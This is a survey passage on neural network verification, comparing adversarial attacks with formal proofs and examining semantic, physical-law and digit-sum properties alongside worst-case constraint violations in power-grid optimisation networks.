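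Attacks are a much stronger alternative to proof than random sampling is. A successful attack establishes a violation, so a proof would add nothing. In *The challenge of verification and testing of machine learning* (2017), Goodfellow and Papernot acknowledged that the models of the time were so easy to break that testing them on unusual inputs was enough to expose their flaws. They expected this to change as models became more robust. They argued that security requires an upper limit on the number of failures, while testing gives only a lower one.

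The results of Tjeng and colleagues fit this expectation. PGD found 94% of the vulnerable images at a change of 0.1, but only 80% at 0.4. The solver found a counterexample for every image that PGD had broken, and for others that PGD had missed. PGD tended to miss images whose nearest counterexample was close to the edge of the permitted region, where few starting points lead to it. Tjeng and colleagues point out that somebody could exploit this by training a network so that most of its counterexamples lie near that edge, which would make it look robust under attack when it isn't.

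Attacks that follow the slope can also fail where the slope is zero. Suppose the function 5 · ReLU(x − 0.8), for x between 0 and 1, must stay at or below 0.9. It breaks this limit when x is above 0.98. But it is flat below 0.8, so a search that starts there never moves. This happens to four starts in five. Interval bounds do not depend on the slope at any particular point, and they show at once that the function might reach 1. Tjeng and colleagues recall a similar problem in practice, where several published defences seemed to work until other researchers designed attacks to get around the missing slopes.

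Still, strong attacks are arguably enough for many purposes. An attack only requires running the network and computing gradients, so it works on models that no complete verifier can handle. It also gives developers a concrete failure to study. For small changes, its estimate of the share of vulnerable images may be very close to the truth. In the first row of the table, PGD was off by 0.27 percentage points, while the relaxation was off by 1.44. On another of Tjeng and colleagues' digit classifiers, the solver found only 0.11 percentage points more vulnerable images than PGD and ran out of time on a further 3%. Someone who only wanted a rough estimate of that share would have gained little from the solver.

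These figures are also old and come from one attack on small networks. Today's attack suites combine several methods with many restarts, and would probably miss less. Recent work on verifiers does not show how much less, because it mostly compares verifiers with one another. For example, Zhang and colleagues made branch and bound start with the subproblems most likely to contain a counterexample. This sped up verification by up to 80 times on small colour photographs, with the largest gains where the property was false. But the speedup does not show how many of the counterexamples a strong attack would also have found.

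How much a proof adds depends mainly on how much a single missed counterexample matters. When the result is a share of test images, missing a counterexample for one image in a hundred barely changes it. When the property is a single limit that must hold throughout a large region, as in the collision-avoidance networks, one counterexample makes the claim false, and no number of failed attacks can rule one out. A proof can, at least for the network as a mathematical function, though *No Soundness in the Real World* (2025) found that leading verifiers do not cover every way real computers may carry out the calculation. Proof is also needed when a model faces determined attackers, since they can use methods that the developers never tried.

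## Do models that test alike differ when label meanings and physical laws are checked?

In 2019, Qin and colleagues at DeepMind considered a developer who has two models for the same task and cannot tell from their test scores which is better. They checked whether verifying a property related to the task would identify the better model. Most verifiers at the time could handle only properties that are linear in a network's outputs, such as the score for "cat" staying above the score for "dog", so the group needed more meaningful properties and a way to verify them.

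### Three properties

**Expected semantic distance** is the average distance in meaning between the true label and the model's labels, weighted by the model's probabilities. If i is the true label of image x, d(i, j) is the distance from i to label j, and P(j | x) is the probability the network gives to j, the requirement is

Σⱼ d(i, j) · P(j | x) ≤ 0.23.

Qin and colleagues applied it to CIFAR-10, a collection of small colour photographs of six kinds of animal and four kinds of vehicle. They took the distances from WordNet, a database that arranges English words in a tree by meaning, so that fewer steps between two words means a smaller distance. The distances run from 0 (automobile and truck) to 0.28 (airplane and cat, among others). If a network gives a photograph of an airplane a 90% probability of being an airplane and 10% of being a cat, the expected distance is 0.028. Every distance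 between an animal and a vehicle is at least 0.26 and every distance within one group is at most 0.22, so the threshold of 0.23 falls between the two ranges. The tree has some quirks, such as a frog being closer to a bird (0.08) than a cat is to a dog (0.13).

**Energy** is the property for a network that predicts where a swinging pendulum will be a tenth of a second later. The state of the pendulum consists of its horizontal position w, its height h and its angular velocity ω. With mass m, length l and gravitational acceleration g, its energy is

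E(w, h, ω) = mgh + ½ml²ω².

Friction slows this pendulum and nothing pushes it, so the predicted next state (w′, h′, ω′) must never have more energy than the current one:

E(w′, h′, ω′) ≤ E(w, h, ω).

This condition needs no labels, because it compares the network's output with its own input.

**Digit sums** matter to an accounting system that reads handwritten digits and adds them up. Let i₁ and i₂ be the true digits, and let j₁ and j₂ be readings drawn according to the network's probabilities. The requirement is that the expected value of

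|(j₁ + j₂) − (i₁ + i₂)|

be at most 1, and it extends in the obvious way to longer sums. Reading a 3 as a 4 does no harm if the network also reads a 7 as a 6, since the errors cancel. Reading a 1 as a 7 is costly.

All three properties must hold for every input that can be made by changing each number in a test input by at most δ.

### Exponentials and products

The triangle relaxation covers the ReLU units inside the network, but these properties add curves of their own. A classifier converts its scores y into probabilities with the softmax function, P(j | x) = exp(yⱼ) / Σₖ exp(yₖ). The denominator is always positive, so multiplying the distance condition by it changes nothing and gives

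F = Σⱼ (dⱼ − 0.23) · exp(yⱼ) ≤ 0,

where dⱼ is short for d(i, j). F is now a weighted sum of exponentials. An exponential curve bends upwards, so a chord (a straight line joining two of its points) lies above the curve between those points. The verifier has a lower and an upper limit for each score. It draws the chord between them and pretends that the exponential can lie anywhere between the curve and the chord. Tangent lines stand in for the curve itself, which lets a linear program do the rest.

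The chord is looser when the score has a wider range. If the score can vary between −1 and 1, the chord is at 1.54 where the true value is 1, but if it can vary only between −0.1 and 0.1, the chord is at 1.005. The overestimate matters for labels with a distance above 0.23, because their weights in F are positive, while the underestimate matters for closer labels.

The energy property contains squares, and the method for handling them covers the product of any two inputs or outputs. Suppose a and b lie between −1 and 1, and let p be their product. Neither a + 1 nor b + 1 can be negative, so (a + 1)(b + 1) ≥ 0, which gives p ≥ −a − b − 1. Three similar arguments give p ≥ a + b − 1, p ≤ 1 + a − b and p ≤ 1 − a + b. These four linear constraints bound the product only loosely. At a = b = 0, they allow any p from −1 to 1, although the true product is 0.

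Linear constraints like these treat each product separately, so they allow ab to be 1 while a² and b² are both 0. No real numbers satisfy this, because (a − b)² = a² − 2ab + b² cannot be negative. A semidefinite constraint rules out every contradiction of this kind by requiring that no weighted sum of the variables have a negative square, but it makes the problem much slower to solve as the number of variables grows. It helped only slightly on the pendulum, where Qin and colleagues could verify 0.9% more test states with it at a δ of up to 0.02, and 4.8% more at 0.06.

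### What the relaxations missed

Qin and colleagues estimated how many true cases their verifier failed to prove by comparing its verification bound with an adversarial bound from a gradient search with 20 random starts. For semantic distance, the two bounds were less than 0.9 percentage points apart for pixel changes of up to 6/255 (6 of the 255 brightness steps), so the verifier's relaxation was close to exact in that range. Each check took 3 to 10 seconds per image on a network with 860,000 weights.

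The pendulum has only three input numbers, so the property could also be checked by brute force on a grid of 239,000 points. At a δ of 0.02, the grid check found no violation in the neighborhoods of 73.98% of the test states, and the relaxation proved the property for 70.00%. At 0.06, the gap grew to 22.05 percentage points. The grid check can't prove the property, but it probably misses few violations with so few inputs and a network of 120 weights.

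The paper gives two sets of figures for digit sums. The gap reported in the main text for two digits and model A differs from the one in an appendix.

| Gap between the two bounds, in percentage points | Changes up to 2/255 | Changes up to 6/255 |
|---|---|---|
| Two digits, main text | under 1.5 | about 13 |
| Two digits, appendix | 4.2 | 19.9 |
| Three digits, appendix | 14.1 | 49.7 |
| Four digits, appendix | 26.1 | 51.8 |

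The paper doesn't explain the difference. On both sets, the method works acceptably for two digits and small changes. With four digits and larger changes, the verifier leaves about half of the cases undecided. Qin and colleagues suspected that the cause was the products of probabilities, which become more numerous as the sum gets longer.

Later work suggests that adding digits together need not lower the verified share much when the pixel changes are very small. *A Scalable Approach to Probabilistic Neuro-Symbolic Verification* (Manginas, Manginas and colleagues, 2025) checked whether a system that adds up digits read by a 98%-accurate network still gives the correct answer when each pixel can change by 0.001, about an eighth of the smaller change in the table. The verified share fell from 90.60% for two digits to 76.67% for five, and treating the addition exactly raised the five-digit share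 only to 78.31%. If each digit passed or failed independently, a share of 90.60% for two digits would imply about 78.1% for five, so nearly all of the decline comes from having more digits to get right.

### Model A against model B

For the pendulum, Qin and colleagues generated 90,000 pairs of successive states in a physics simulator and set aside 27,000 for testing. They trained model B only to predict the next state accurately. They trained model A with two further penalties, one for any difference between predicted and true energy and one for any gain in energy. At a δ of 0.06, which lets the angular velocity vary by 0.6 radians per second in either direction, they verified the energy property for the regions around 64.16% of the test states for model A and 34.53% for model B.

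They then let each model run on its own predictions for 200 steps, or 20 seconds of simulated time. Small errors can build up over that many steps. For example, a model that added 1% to the energy at every step would multiply it sevenfold by the end. Model A stayed close to the simulator's trajectory and came to rest hanging straight down, as a real pendulum would, but Model B was still swinging when the run ended.

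On CIFAR-10, the verified share for semantic distance was 93.5% for model A and 84.3% for model B. The paper does not state the size of the pixel changes used. To illustrate the difference, Qin and colleagues blended photographs of an airplane, a ship and a truck in varying proportions and mapped the blends, colouring each by the label the network gave it. The blends contain only vehicles, so labelling one "bird", "cat" or "frog" is the kind of mistake the property is meant to limit. Model A's map was more consistent. An appendix shows a second set of blends.

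These results suggest that models that test alike can differ on these properties, but the evidence is limited. It consists of one pair of models for each of the two properties, one plotted rollout, and two sets of blended pictures that the researchers chose. Nobody counted the animal labels in the pictures. The blends also lie far outside the small regions that the verifier checked, so they illustrate a related behaviour rather than the verified one. The paper says that its experiments demonstrate the value of verification for each property, but for digit sums it describes only a model A, so there is no comparison.

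The pendulum figures are also inconsistent. The share of test states that pass at a δ of 0.06 cannot exceed the 73.98% that passed at 0.02, because the larger region contains the smaller one. With a gap of 22.05 points, the relaxation should have verified at most 51.93%, but the paper reports 64.16% for model A. Model B's 34.53% would be compatible with the gap, so the tightness results may come from model B, although the paper attributes them to model A.

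### Was the accuracy equal?

The argument depends on ordinary testing being unable to tell the models apart, and the paper reports that each pair had similar accuracy. For the pendulum, model A, which had the better physics, had an average prediction error of 0.072 on the test set, a third higher than model B's 0.054.

A developer who went by the test score would have chosen model B, which did worse over 200 steps. But the difference in scores also means that the two models did not test alike. Qin and colleagues trained model A to get the energy right, and that training could have improved the verified share and the rollout separately. The experiment shows that adding energy penalties helped with both, but it doesn't show whether a higher verified share would predict better rollouts among models trained in the same way.

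For CIFAR-10, the paper reports the networks' local robustness but not their accuracy. Model A was verifiably robust to pixel changes of 8/255 on 24.61% of test images, and model B to changes of 2/255 on 39.25%. The group used a training method from *Scaling provable adversarial defenses* (Wong, Metzen and colleagues, 2018), which reports the method's effect on accuracy. Its single networks trained for changes of 2/255 classified 61% to 69% of unaltered test images correctly, compared with 19% to 29% for those trained for 8/255.

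If models A and B resembled the networks of Wong and colleagues, model A was far less accurate than model B. This evidence is indirect because the architectures and results differed. Model A's 24.61% is slightly better than the result of their best single network at that size of change, while model B's 39.25% is worse than any of their results at its own size. Models A and B may have differed less in accuracy than those networks did, but similar accuracy would be surprising.

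Model A may have misclassified many of the 93.5% of test images around which the verifier proved the property. If it classified 29% of the test images correctly, like the best of those networks, the verifier would have proved the property around images it misclassified for almost two thirds of the test set. The property permits this if the wrong label is close enough in meaning or the network is unsure enough.

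### Properties that a useless model satisfies

A network can satisfy the semantic property without having learned anything. Imagine one that ignores the image and gives each of the ten labels a probability of 0.1. Its expected distance is then a tenth of the sum of the distances from the true label to the others. Qin and colleagues do not give this figure, but adding up the rows of their distance table produces it:

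| True label | Expected distance when every label has probability 0.1 |
|---|---|
| bird | 0.191 |
| dog | 0.195 |
| frog | 0.200 |
| automobile, truck | 0.206 |
| cat | 0.207 |
| deer, horse | 0.216 |
| ship | 0.222 |
| airplane | 0.225 |

Every value is below 0.23, so this network would have a verification bound of 100% for changes of any size, higher than model A's or model B's.

The same table shows that the threshold allows some of the mistakes it was meant to stop. If a network assigns an image of an airplane a probability of 80% for "cat" and 20% for "airplane", it misclassifies the image but still meets the specification, because the expected distance is only 0.224. With the remaining probability on "airplane", the property fails only when the probability of "cat" exceeds 82%.

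Low confidence therefore helps a model pass, and it may have helped model A. A network that is right about a quarter of the time, trained with a loss that penalizes confident mistakes, will probably spread its probability widely. Some of the 9.2-point advantage could come from this low confidence rather than from having learned more about what animals and vehicles are. A lower threshold would be harder to pass by guessing, but it would also forbid some confident mistakes within a group, which the property is supposed to allow.

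A network can also satisfy the energy property while predicting the wrong motion. A network that copies its input to its output predicts that the pendulum never moves, even if it starts in mid-air. The energy never rises, so the property holds everywhere. ReLU units can copy the input exactly, since ReLU(x) − ReLU(−x) = x. Similarly, Manginas and colleagues verify the driving rule that a red light or a car in front means "brake", which a system that always brakes would obey.

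The digit-sum property is harder to pass by guessing than the semantic one. If a network gives every digit a probability of 0.1, its expected error on a two-digit sum is at least 3.3, far above the limit of 1, so low confidence counts against a model. The digit network that Qin and colleagues used had been trained to be robust, but it met the property for only 72.6% of digit pairs even when no pixels changed. The semantic threshold is above the score for pure guessing, while the digit-sum threshold is well below it. Anyone who writes such a property can calculate the score for guessing in advance.

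The share of inputs verified for a property like these means little without the model's accuracy and confidence. Qin and colleagues could have addressed much of the problem by reporting both for each model and by giving separate verified shares for correctly and incorrectly classified images.

A convincing comparison would include several training runs of each kind of model, since D'Amour and colleagues found that the random seed alone can change behaviour considerably. It would check all the models on the same input regions and report the adversarial bound next to the verification bound. Ideally, no model would have been trained on the property being checked. The final judgement would use a measure separate from that property, such as the average error of many rollouts, or the number of vehicles that each model mistakes for animals in new photographs.

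### Closer comparisons of label meanings

No study meets all of these conditions, but some meet more of them. Zhang and Evans (2018), in *Cost-Sensitive Robustness against Adversarial Examples*, also divided CIFAR-10 into animals and vehicles. They trained networks with the same architecture against the same pixel changes of 2/255. One network was trained to resist every kind of mistake, and others were trained to resist only mistakes between the two groups. They counted an image as safe if a relaxation proved that the true label always scored at least as high as every label in the other group.

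For animal photographs, the relaxation could not rule out a vehicle label in 16.67% of cases with the general network and 7.42% with the specialised one. For vehicle photographs, the figures were 12.07% and 8.00%. The specialised networks also made fewer ordinary errors, 26.65% and 27.60% against 31.80% for the general network, so they did not give up accuracy for the guarantee. The comparison of models A and B lacked these ordinary error rates. They are needed here too, because a network that ranked every animal above every vehicle, whatever the picture, would pass this check on every animal photograph.

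Zhang and Evans also come closest to providing the missing comparison for digits. They imagined a forger who alters a cheque so that a digit is read as a larger one, and set the cost of each mistake to the square of the difference between the two digits. Two networks with almost the same ordinary error, 3.39% and 3.47%, had average costs of 2.245 and 0.947. An ordinary test would hardly have distinguished them, although the first network's average cost was more than twice the second's.

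Both results share a weakness with the pendulum experiment: the better network was trained on the property being measured. Zhang and Evans also give no adversarial bounds, so part of the difference could come from some networks being easier to verify than others. That part is probably small, because both kinds of network were trained with the same relaxation.

In a starker case, Xin, Chen and colleagues (2023) classified photographs of skin lesions as benign or malignant in *Provably Cost-Sensitive Adversarial Defense via Randomized Smoothing*. Their method adds random noise to many copies of an image and takes the network's most common answer. That answer is guaranteed to stay the same under changes to the image up to a certain size, and a larger majority allows larger changes. The method estimates the majority from a sample, so the guarantee holds with high probability, not certainty. Neither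 a wrong answer nor a network that spreads its probability evenly gets a guarantee, which closes the loophole in the semantic property.

Xin and colleagues compared eight ways of training. Two of the resulting models were almost equally accurate, at 83.1% and 83.2%, but the first had a guarantee against serious mistakes for only 0.79% of the relevant images, compared with 34.4% for the second. The first also recognised only 0.8% of the malignant lesions, compared with 41.3% for the second. Most lesions in the collection are benign, so a model can be accurate overall by labelling almost all of them benign.

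This difference between models that score alike is large and important, but counting the malignant lesions each model recognised would have been enough to find it without a proof. Ranking the eight models by that count gives nearly the same order as ranking them by their guarantees. Before turning to verification, a developer should check whether a better-chosen test score already separates the models.

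### Closer comparisons of physical laws

Verifiers have become much better at handling physical laws since 2019. *Efficient Error Certification for Physics-Informed Neural Networks* (Eiras, Bibi and colleagues, 2023) calculates guaranteed limits on how far a network that solves a physics equation departs from that equation anywhere in a continuous domain. *Neural Network Verification with Branch-and-Bound for General Nonlinearities* (2024) extended branch and bound to products and other nonlinear functions, which can tighten the kind of relaxation that was loose for the pendulum. The tool alpha-beta-CROWN now includes that method, and *Verifiable Error Bounds for Physics-Informed Neural KKL Observers* (2026) uses the tool to certify the worst departure from an equation in networks that estimate the hidden state of a moving system. This work aims to certify a given network, not to distinguish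 between networks that test alike.

The best comparisons of that kind come from chemistry, and they rely on measurement instead of proof. Chemists use networks called interatomic potentials to predict the energy of a group of atoms and the force on each one, because calculating these with quantum mechanics is slow. In *Learning Smooth and Expressive Interatomic Potentials for Physical Property Prediction* (2025), Fu, Wood and colleagues at Meta trained variants of one model, changing a single design choice each time. They then ran simulations in which the total energy should stay constant.

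| Variant | Energy error (meV per atom) | Force error (meV per ångström) | Conserves energy in simulation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard model | 17.02 | 43.96 | yes |
| Predicts forces separately from energy | 18.66 | 43.62 | no |
| Limits the number of neighbouring atoms | 17.30 | 44.11 | no |
| No smoothing at the cutoff distance | 17.60 | 44.69 | no |

The errors are for a test set of inorganic crystals. On a second test set, of organic molecules, the variant with separate forces was clearly less accurate than the standard model. The variant without smoothing had the same energy error as the standard model and a slightly lower force error, but it still failed to conserve energy.

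The reasons are well understood. A true force is the slope of the energy, so if a network predicts the two separately, atoms can travel round a closed loop and come back with more energy than they started with. Limiting the number of neighbours makes the energy jump whenever one atom replaces another on the list. Without smoothing, an atom's influence stops abruptly at the cutoff distance.

This comparison is fairer than the one between models A and B because the variants shared their data and training settings, had similar test errors, and no energy penalty favoured one of them. Fu and colleagues also found that among models that conserve energy, test error was a better guide to how well a model predicts physical properties such as vibrations in crystals. The check therefore helped show when the test score could be trusted, though it covered only a finite sample of 81 simulations of inorganic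 materials and 7 of organic molecules.

*Reference-free certification of machine-learning interatomic potentials* (Hänseroth and Dreßler, 2026) extended the comparison to 64 published potentials and fourteen checks. For example, rotating a molecule must not change its energy, and a simulation run forwards and then backwards must return to its starting point. Models with comparable reported accuracy differed by a factor of about a hundred on these checks. As with the pendulum, further training reduced one potential's test errors while its physics deteriorated, until simulations with it failed. *ILMlip* (2026) reports a smaller case from the same set of checks, in which a single model keeps its stresses consistent with its energies but an averaged version does not.

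Hänseroth and Dreßler measure deviations on a few test structures. They call this "certification", but it proves nothing about a whole input region. They also designed the checks not to depend on whether a potential reproduces any particular chemistry. A simple formula in which energy depends smoothly on the distances between atoms could pass them all and still describe no real material, so these scores, too, are useful only alongside a measure of accuracy.

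## How much larger are worst-case constraint violations than a test set shows?

A verified share measures how often a model might break a rule, but not how badly. For physical limits, the size of the violation matters a great deal. An operator might tolerate a power line that is 1% over its rating, but not one that carries twice its rating. Researchers who apply neural networks to electricity grids have therefore computed the worst-case violation and compared it with the violations in their data.

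### Predicting power-station settings

Grid operators must repeatedly decide how much each power station should produce. Total output must match demand at the lowest possible cost, without any station exceeding its limits or any line carrying more than its rating. Engineers call this problem optimal power flow. A conventional solver can handle it, but may be too slow for an operator who wants to examine tens of thousands of demand scenarios. A neural network trained on solved examples can answer a hundred or more times faster, but its answers aren't guaranteed to stay within the limits.

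Venzke, Qu and colleagues (2020), in *Learning Optimal Power Flow*, computed how badly such networks can break the limits. They used seven test grids with 9 to 300 buses, the points where lines meet and where stations and customers connect. Each load could vary independently between 60% and 100% of its maximum, so the input region was a large block rather than a small neighbourhood around a known input. For each grid, they drew 100,000 random load patterns, solved them with a conventional program, trained on 80,000 and kept 20,000 for testing. They trained five networks per grid, each with three layers of 50 ReLU units, and reported averages. On the test set, the mean error was below 1% of a station's range on every grid.

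The neural network predicts the output of every station except the slack generator, which covers the difference between demand and predicted supply. Venzke and colleagues used a simplified model of the grid in which the flow on a line is a weighted sum of loads and station outputs. That let them add the violation to an exact encoding of the neural network and use a solver to maximise it over the whole region. The table gives the largest amount, in megawatts, by which any station went outside its limits.

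| Buses | Loads | Average over the test set | Worst in all 100,000 samples | Computed worst case |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 9 | 3 | 0.07 | 2.5 | 2.8 |
| 30 | 21 | 0.00 | 1.7 | 3.6 |
| 39 | 21 | 0.71 | 51.9 | 270.6 |
| 57 | 42 | 0.24 | 4.2 | 23.7 |
| 118 | 99 | 8.21 | 149.4 | 997.8 |
| 162 | 113 | 9.11 | 228.0 | 1,563.3 |
| 300 | 199 | 15.33 | 474.5 | 3,658.5 |

On the 118-bus grid, the test set shows a station exceeding its limits by about 8 MW on average, while the computed worst case is nearly 1,000 MW, or 23.5% of the grid's maximum demand. Much of that difference can be found without a verifier, because the worst of the 100,000 samples is already 18 times the average. The solver's worst case is 6.7 times the violation in that sample. Venzke and colleagues also report that their worst cases are on average 255 times the test-set averages, but comparing a maximum with a mean understates how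 much the data reveal.

Across station and line limits on all seven grids, the largest violation the solver found was on average 6.7 times the largest in the samples, and at most 32.7 times. The maximum comes from line overloads on the 118-bus grid, where the largest overload was 15.6 MW in the samples and 510.8 MW with the solver. This case raises the average, and the median of the thirteen ratios is 5.2. On the 57-bus grid, the solver found no load pattern that overloads any line, which Venzke and colleagues present as a certificate that none exists.

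Cost was a milder problem. On the five grids where the solver could calculate the largest excess over the optimal cost, that excess was at most 3.8% of the cost of running the grid at full load. At lower loads, the same excess is a larger share of the optimal cost. The solver did not finish within three hours on the two largest grids, because calculating the excess requires encoding the conditions for an optimal solution as well as the network.

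### Where the worst inputs lie

Venzke and colleagues repeated the calculation on smaller input regions. When they narrowed every load's range from 60–100% to 68–92%, every worst case on the three grids they examined fell below 20% of its original value. The worst inputs must therefore lie near the edge of the original region.

Random samples rarely reach very high or very low total demand when a grid has many loads. Suppose 99 loads of equal size vary independently between 60% and 100% of their maximum. High and low values largely cancel, so total demand stays around 80% with a standard deviation of only 1.2 percentage points. Even in 100,000 samples, it would hardly ever fall below 75% or rise above 85%. Real loads differ in size, which widens the spread somewhat, but a solver can set every load to its maximum at once. In the table, the ratio of computed to sampled worst case rises steadily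 from 1.1 on the grid with 3 loads to 7.7 on the grid with 199.

The slack generator probably contributes to these violations because it absorbs the prediction errors of all the other generators. It had the worst violation of any generator in 18 of 35 trained networks, and in 24 of the 35, the worst overload was on a line directly connected to it.

Venzke and colleagues suggest, as a remedy, training on a wider region than the network will face in use. This is easy at the lower end but may not be possible at the upper end, because they found that the power-flow problem often had no solution at loads above 100%, so there would be no correct answer to train on.

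A worst case at the edge of the region may also be a load pattern that never occurs. Demand in neighbouring towns tends to rise and fall together, but this region allows one town to be at 60% while the next is at 100%. The computed figures are worst cases for the stated region, so they can be no more realistic than that region.

### Units that never switched

An exact encoding needs no binary variable for a ReLU unit whose input provably keeps the same sign throughout the region. As a shortcut, Venzke and colleagues fixed every unit whose input kept the same sign on all their training and test samples. On average, they fixed 17.1% of the units as on and 39.4% as off.

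For example, let y = 10 · ReLU(x − 0.9) for x between 0 and 1, and suppose no sample has x above 0.9, so the unit is off on all the data. If its switch is fixed at "off", the constraints allow only inputs where the unit is off. The solver therefore searches only x from 0 to 0.9 and returns a maximum of 0 for y. The true maximum is 1, at x = 1.

The shortcut can exclude bad inputs in this way, but it should not produce false violations, because the encoding matches the network on the inputs that remain in the search. (This would not hold if a programmer replaced a fixed unit by zero without also requiring its input to be negative, but running the network on the reported load pattern would reveal the mistake.) The 997.8 MW is therefore best read as a real violation, though the true worst case may be higher. The claim of no line overloads on the 57-bus grid is less certain, because it depends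 on the solver having searched all possible inputs.

Venzke and colleagues describe the shortcut and report how many units it affected, but they call their results exact and provable without a caveat. The certificate may well be correct. Many of the fixed units may have inputs that cannot change sign, and bounds computed before fixing any units could have confirmed this for each one. Without that check, some units might switch near the edge of the region, where the worst inputs lie and where there may be too few samples to show the switch.

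### Lower worst cases with similar averages

If random samples miss the worst inputs, lowering the average error need not lower the worst case. In *Physics-Informed Neural Networks for Minimising Worst-Case Violations in DC Optimal Power Flow*, Nellikkath and Chatzivasileiadis (2021) tried to reduce the worst case with physics-informed networks, which are penalised during training whenever their output breaks the equations of the system they model. The penalty needs no solved examples, so training can also include load patterns for which nobody has computed the answer. They tested three penalties for power stations operating outside their limits and one for any departure from the full set of conditions for an optimal solution.

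These are their results for the 118-bus grid:

| Training | Mean error | Average station violation, test set (MW) | Computed worst case (MW) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 0.68% | 0.66 | 572 |
| Penalty on the violation | 0.89% | 1.57 | 246 |
| Penalty on its square | 0.69% | 0.58 | 209 |
| Penalty on its exponential | 1.01% | 3.23 | 177 |
| Penalty on all optimality conditions | 1.24% | 3.01 | 209 |

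The network with the smallest worst-case violation has the largest average violation, almost five times the ordinary network's. A developer who chose by the average would have rejected it. The network trained with the squared penalty has nearly the same test figures as the ordinary network, but its worst-case violation is 63% lower.

Nellikkath and Chatzivasileiadis chose the penalty weights that gave the lowest worst-case station violation, so the comparison on that measure favours the penalised networks. On the 162-bus grid, the network with the full set of conditions cut the worst station violation from 1,725 to 696 MW, but its worst-case excess cost rose from 58% to 69%. Training took almost three times as long as for an ordinary network.

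### A ceiling of 3,820

The simplified model of the grid leaves out voltages. In the full equations for alternating current, power depends on products of voltages and currents, so the exact linear encoding no longer applies. Giraud and colleagues (October 2025, since revised) worked with the full equations on grids of up to 793 buses. Their "voltage networks" predict the voltage at every bus, and formulas then use those voltages to calculate the power from each station and the current on each line. For each grid, they trained one network normally and another with a penalty on a computed bound for the worst violation over the whole region, a form of certified training.

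The next table shows how far the voltage networks exceeded the stations' limits on active power, the power that does useful work. The figures are "per unit", where one unit is normally 100 MW in test grids of this kind.

| Buses | Worst on test set, ordinary | Worst on test set, with penalty | Proved ceiling, ordinary | Proved ceiling, with penalty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 57 | 0.10 | 0.30 | 68.89 | 0.73 |
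| 118 | 1.21 | 1.48 | 70.98 | 2.32 |
| 300 | 3.80 | 3.70 | 171.85 | 17.20 |
| 793 | 0.75 | 0.76 | 3,820 | 4.66 |

On the largest grid, the two networks are indistinguishable on the 5,000 test samples, but the upper bounds on their worst-case violations differ by a factor of 820. The ordinary network's bound is a station overload of 3,820 units, though nobody has found an input that causes one that large.

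A ceiling is a limit that the verifier proved the violation never exceeds. Giraud and colleagues looked for the lowest such limit by binary search, with 300 seconds in total for each search on the two larger grids. The search moves to a higher limit when the verifier finds a counterexample or runs out of time. If the verifier times out while checking whether the violation always stays below 2,000, the final ceiling will be above 2,000, even if the violation never exceeds 1. The number 3,820 therefore depends on the time limit and on how loose the verifier's relaxations are, as well as on the network.

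Giraud and colleagues give the same explanation, and another of their experiments supports it. They shrank the input region until it was extremely small, and the ceilings for the penalised voltage networks were still large. The true worst case in such a small region should be close to the network's behaviour at the centre, which can be calculated by running the network once, so a ceiling that stays high must come mostly from the relaxations.

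The figure also looks implausible, since 3,820 units would be about 29 times the entire grid's demand, but that doesn't rule it out. The formulas amplify errors in the predicted voltages. On a line with very low resistance to current, a voltage error of 0.01 can become a current error of about 50 units. The published figures establish only that the ordinary network's true worst case is between 0.75 and 3,820, and the penalised network's is between 0.76 and 4.66.

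These two ranges overlap almost completely at the bottom, so they do not show which network behaves worse. Giraud and colleagues write that their training reduced worst-case violations by one to two orders of magnitude, but they measured a reduction in the ceilings, and some or most of it may come from the penalised networks being easier to verify. A gradient search for bad inputs on both networks would have helped to distinguish smaller violations from easier verification. The test samples can't settle this, partly because the group drew them with loads that tend to move together, while the ceilings cover every combination of loads.

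A low ceiling is still useful, because an engineer can plan for a violation of at most 4.66 units, whereas a ceiling of 3,820 is too high to use. On the 57-bus grid, the verifier proved that the penalised voltage network never overloads a line, giving it a ceiling of zero. The ordinary network also showed no overloads on the test set, but its ceiling was 10.96.

The penalty had drawbacks, mainly on the largest grid, which has 793 buses. Everything else is calculated from the predicted voltages, so a bus can end up with more or less power than its customers need. On the 793-bus grid, the average match at individual loads fell from 89.5% to 84.9% for active power and from 81.7% to 72.0% for reactive power, which does no useful work but is needed to hold voltages steady. The active power mismatch across the whole grid rose from 0.8% to 1.3%, above the 1% that Giraud and colleagues consider acceptable,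 and training time rose from 19.88 to 28.32 hours. On the 300-bus grid, the match at individual loads improved slightly.

The load balance matters for interpreting the ceilings because a network could satisfy every voltage and line limit and still deliver the wrong amount of power, for example by predicting the same acceptable voltages whatever the demand.

### Closing the gap from below

Only a proof can lower the upper bound on the worst violation, but a search can raise the largest violation found. *Compact Optimality Verification for Optimization Proxies* (Chen, Zhao and colleagues, 2024) measured how close these two figures get. Its networks end in extra layers that keep the stations within their limits and match total demand, so those violations cannot happen. The paper instead measures how many dollars more the network's settings cost than the best possible ones, including a charge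 for overloaded lines. In the regions it tests, all loads rise or fall together by up to a chosen percentage, and each can differ from the common trend by up to 5%. This is closer to how demand behaves than letting each load vary independently.

On the 300-bus grid with a common shift of up to 5%, an exact solver needed almost three hours to establish a worst case of about $651,000. A gradient search took under a minute to find a case of $572,000, which is 88% of the true worst case. For a shift of up to 1%, the search reached more than 99%. The search is therefore a very good option when a rough estimate of the worst case is enough.

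With shifts of up to 10%, the exact solver did not finish in six hours, and the worst input it had found cost only $597,000 extra. The true maximum is at least $651,000, because the wider region contains the narrower one, where an input that costly was already known. Even a powerful solver can miss such an input in a long search.

On a grid with 1,354 buses and shifts of up to 20%, the worst input found in six hours, starting from the gradient search's result, cost about $579,000 extra. The proved upper limit was $236 million, about 400 times higher. Judging by the 300-bus results, the true worst case is probably much closer to the lower figure, but no one has shown that. When the question is more complicated, exact worst cases are hard to compute even on much smaller grids. *Quantifying the Worst-Case Projection Error in DC-OPF Proxy Neural Networks* reports them for grids with 3 and 14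 buses, but on 37 buses the smallest gap between the best solution found and the proved limit was 55%.

Some researchers search for the worst case without proving an upper limit on it. In *Maximal Load Shedding Verification for Neural Network Models of AC Line Switching*, Chevalier, Starkenburg and colleagues (2025) trained neural networks to decide which power lines to switch off when wildfire risk is high. After each decision, a conventional program adjusts the power stations to meet as much demand as possible. The researchers then searched for the conditions that leave the most demand unserved. In all twelve combinations of grid and network size, the worst case they found left 1.1 to 3.6 times as much demand unserved as the worst of 100 random samples. The search on the largest network, which had almost 10 million parameters, took about 30 seconds.

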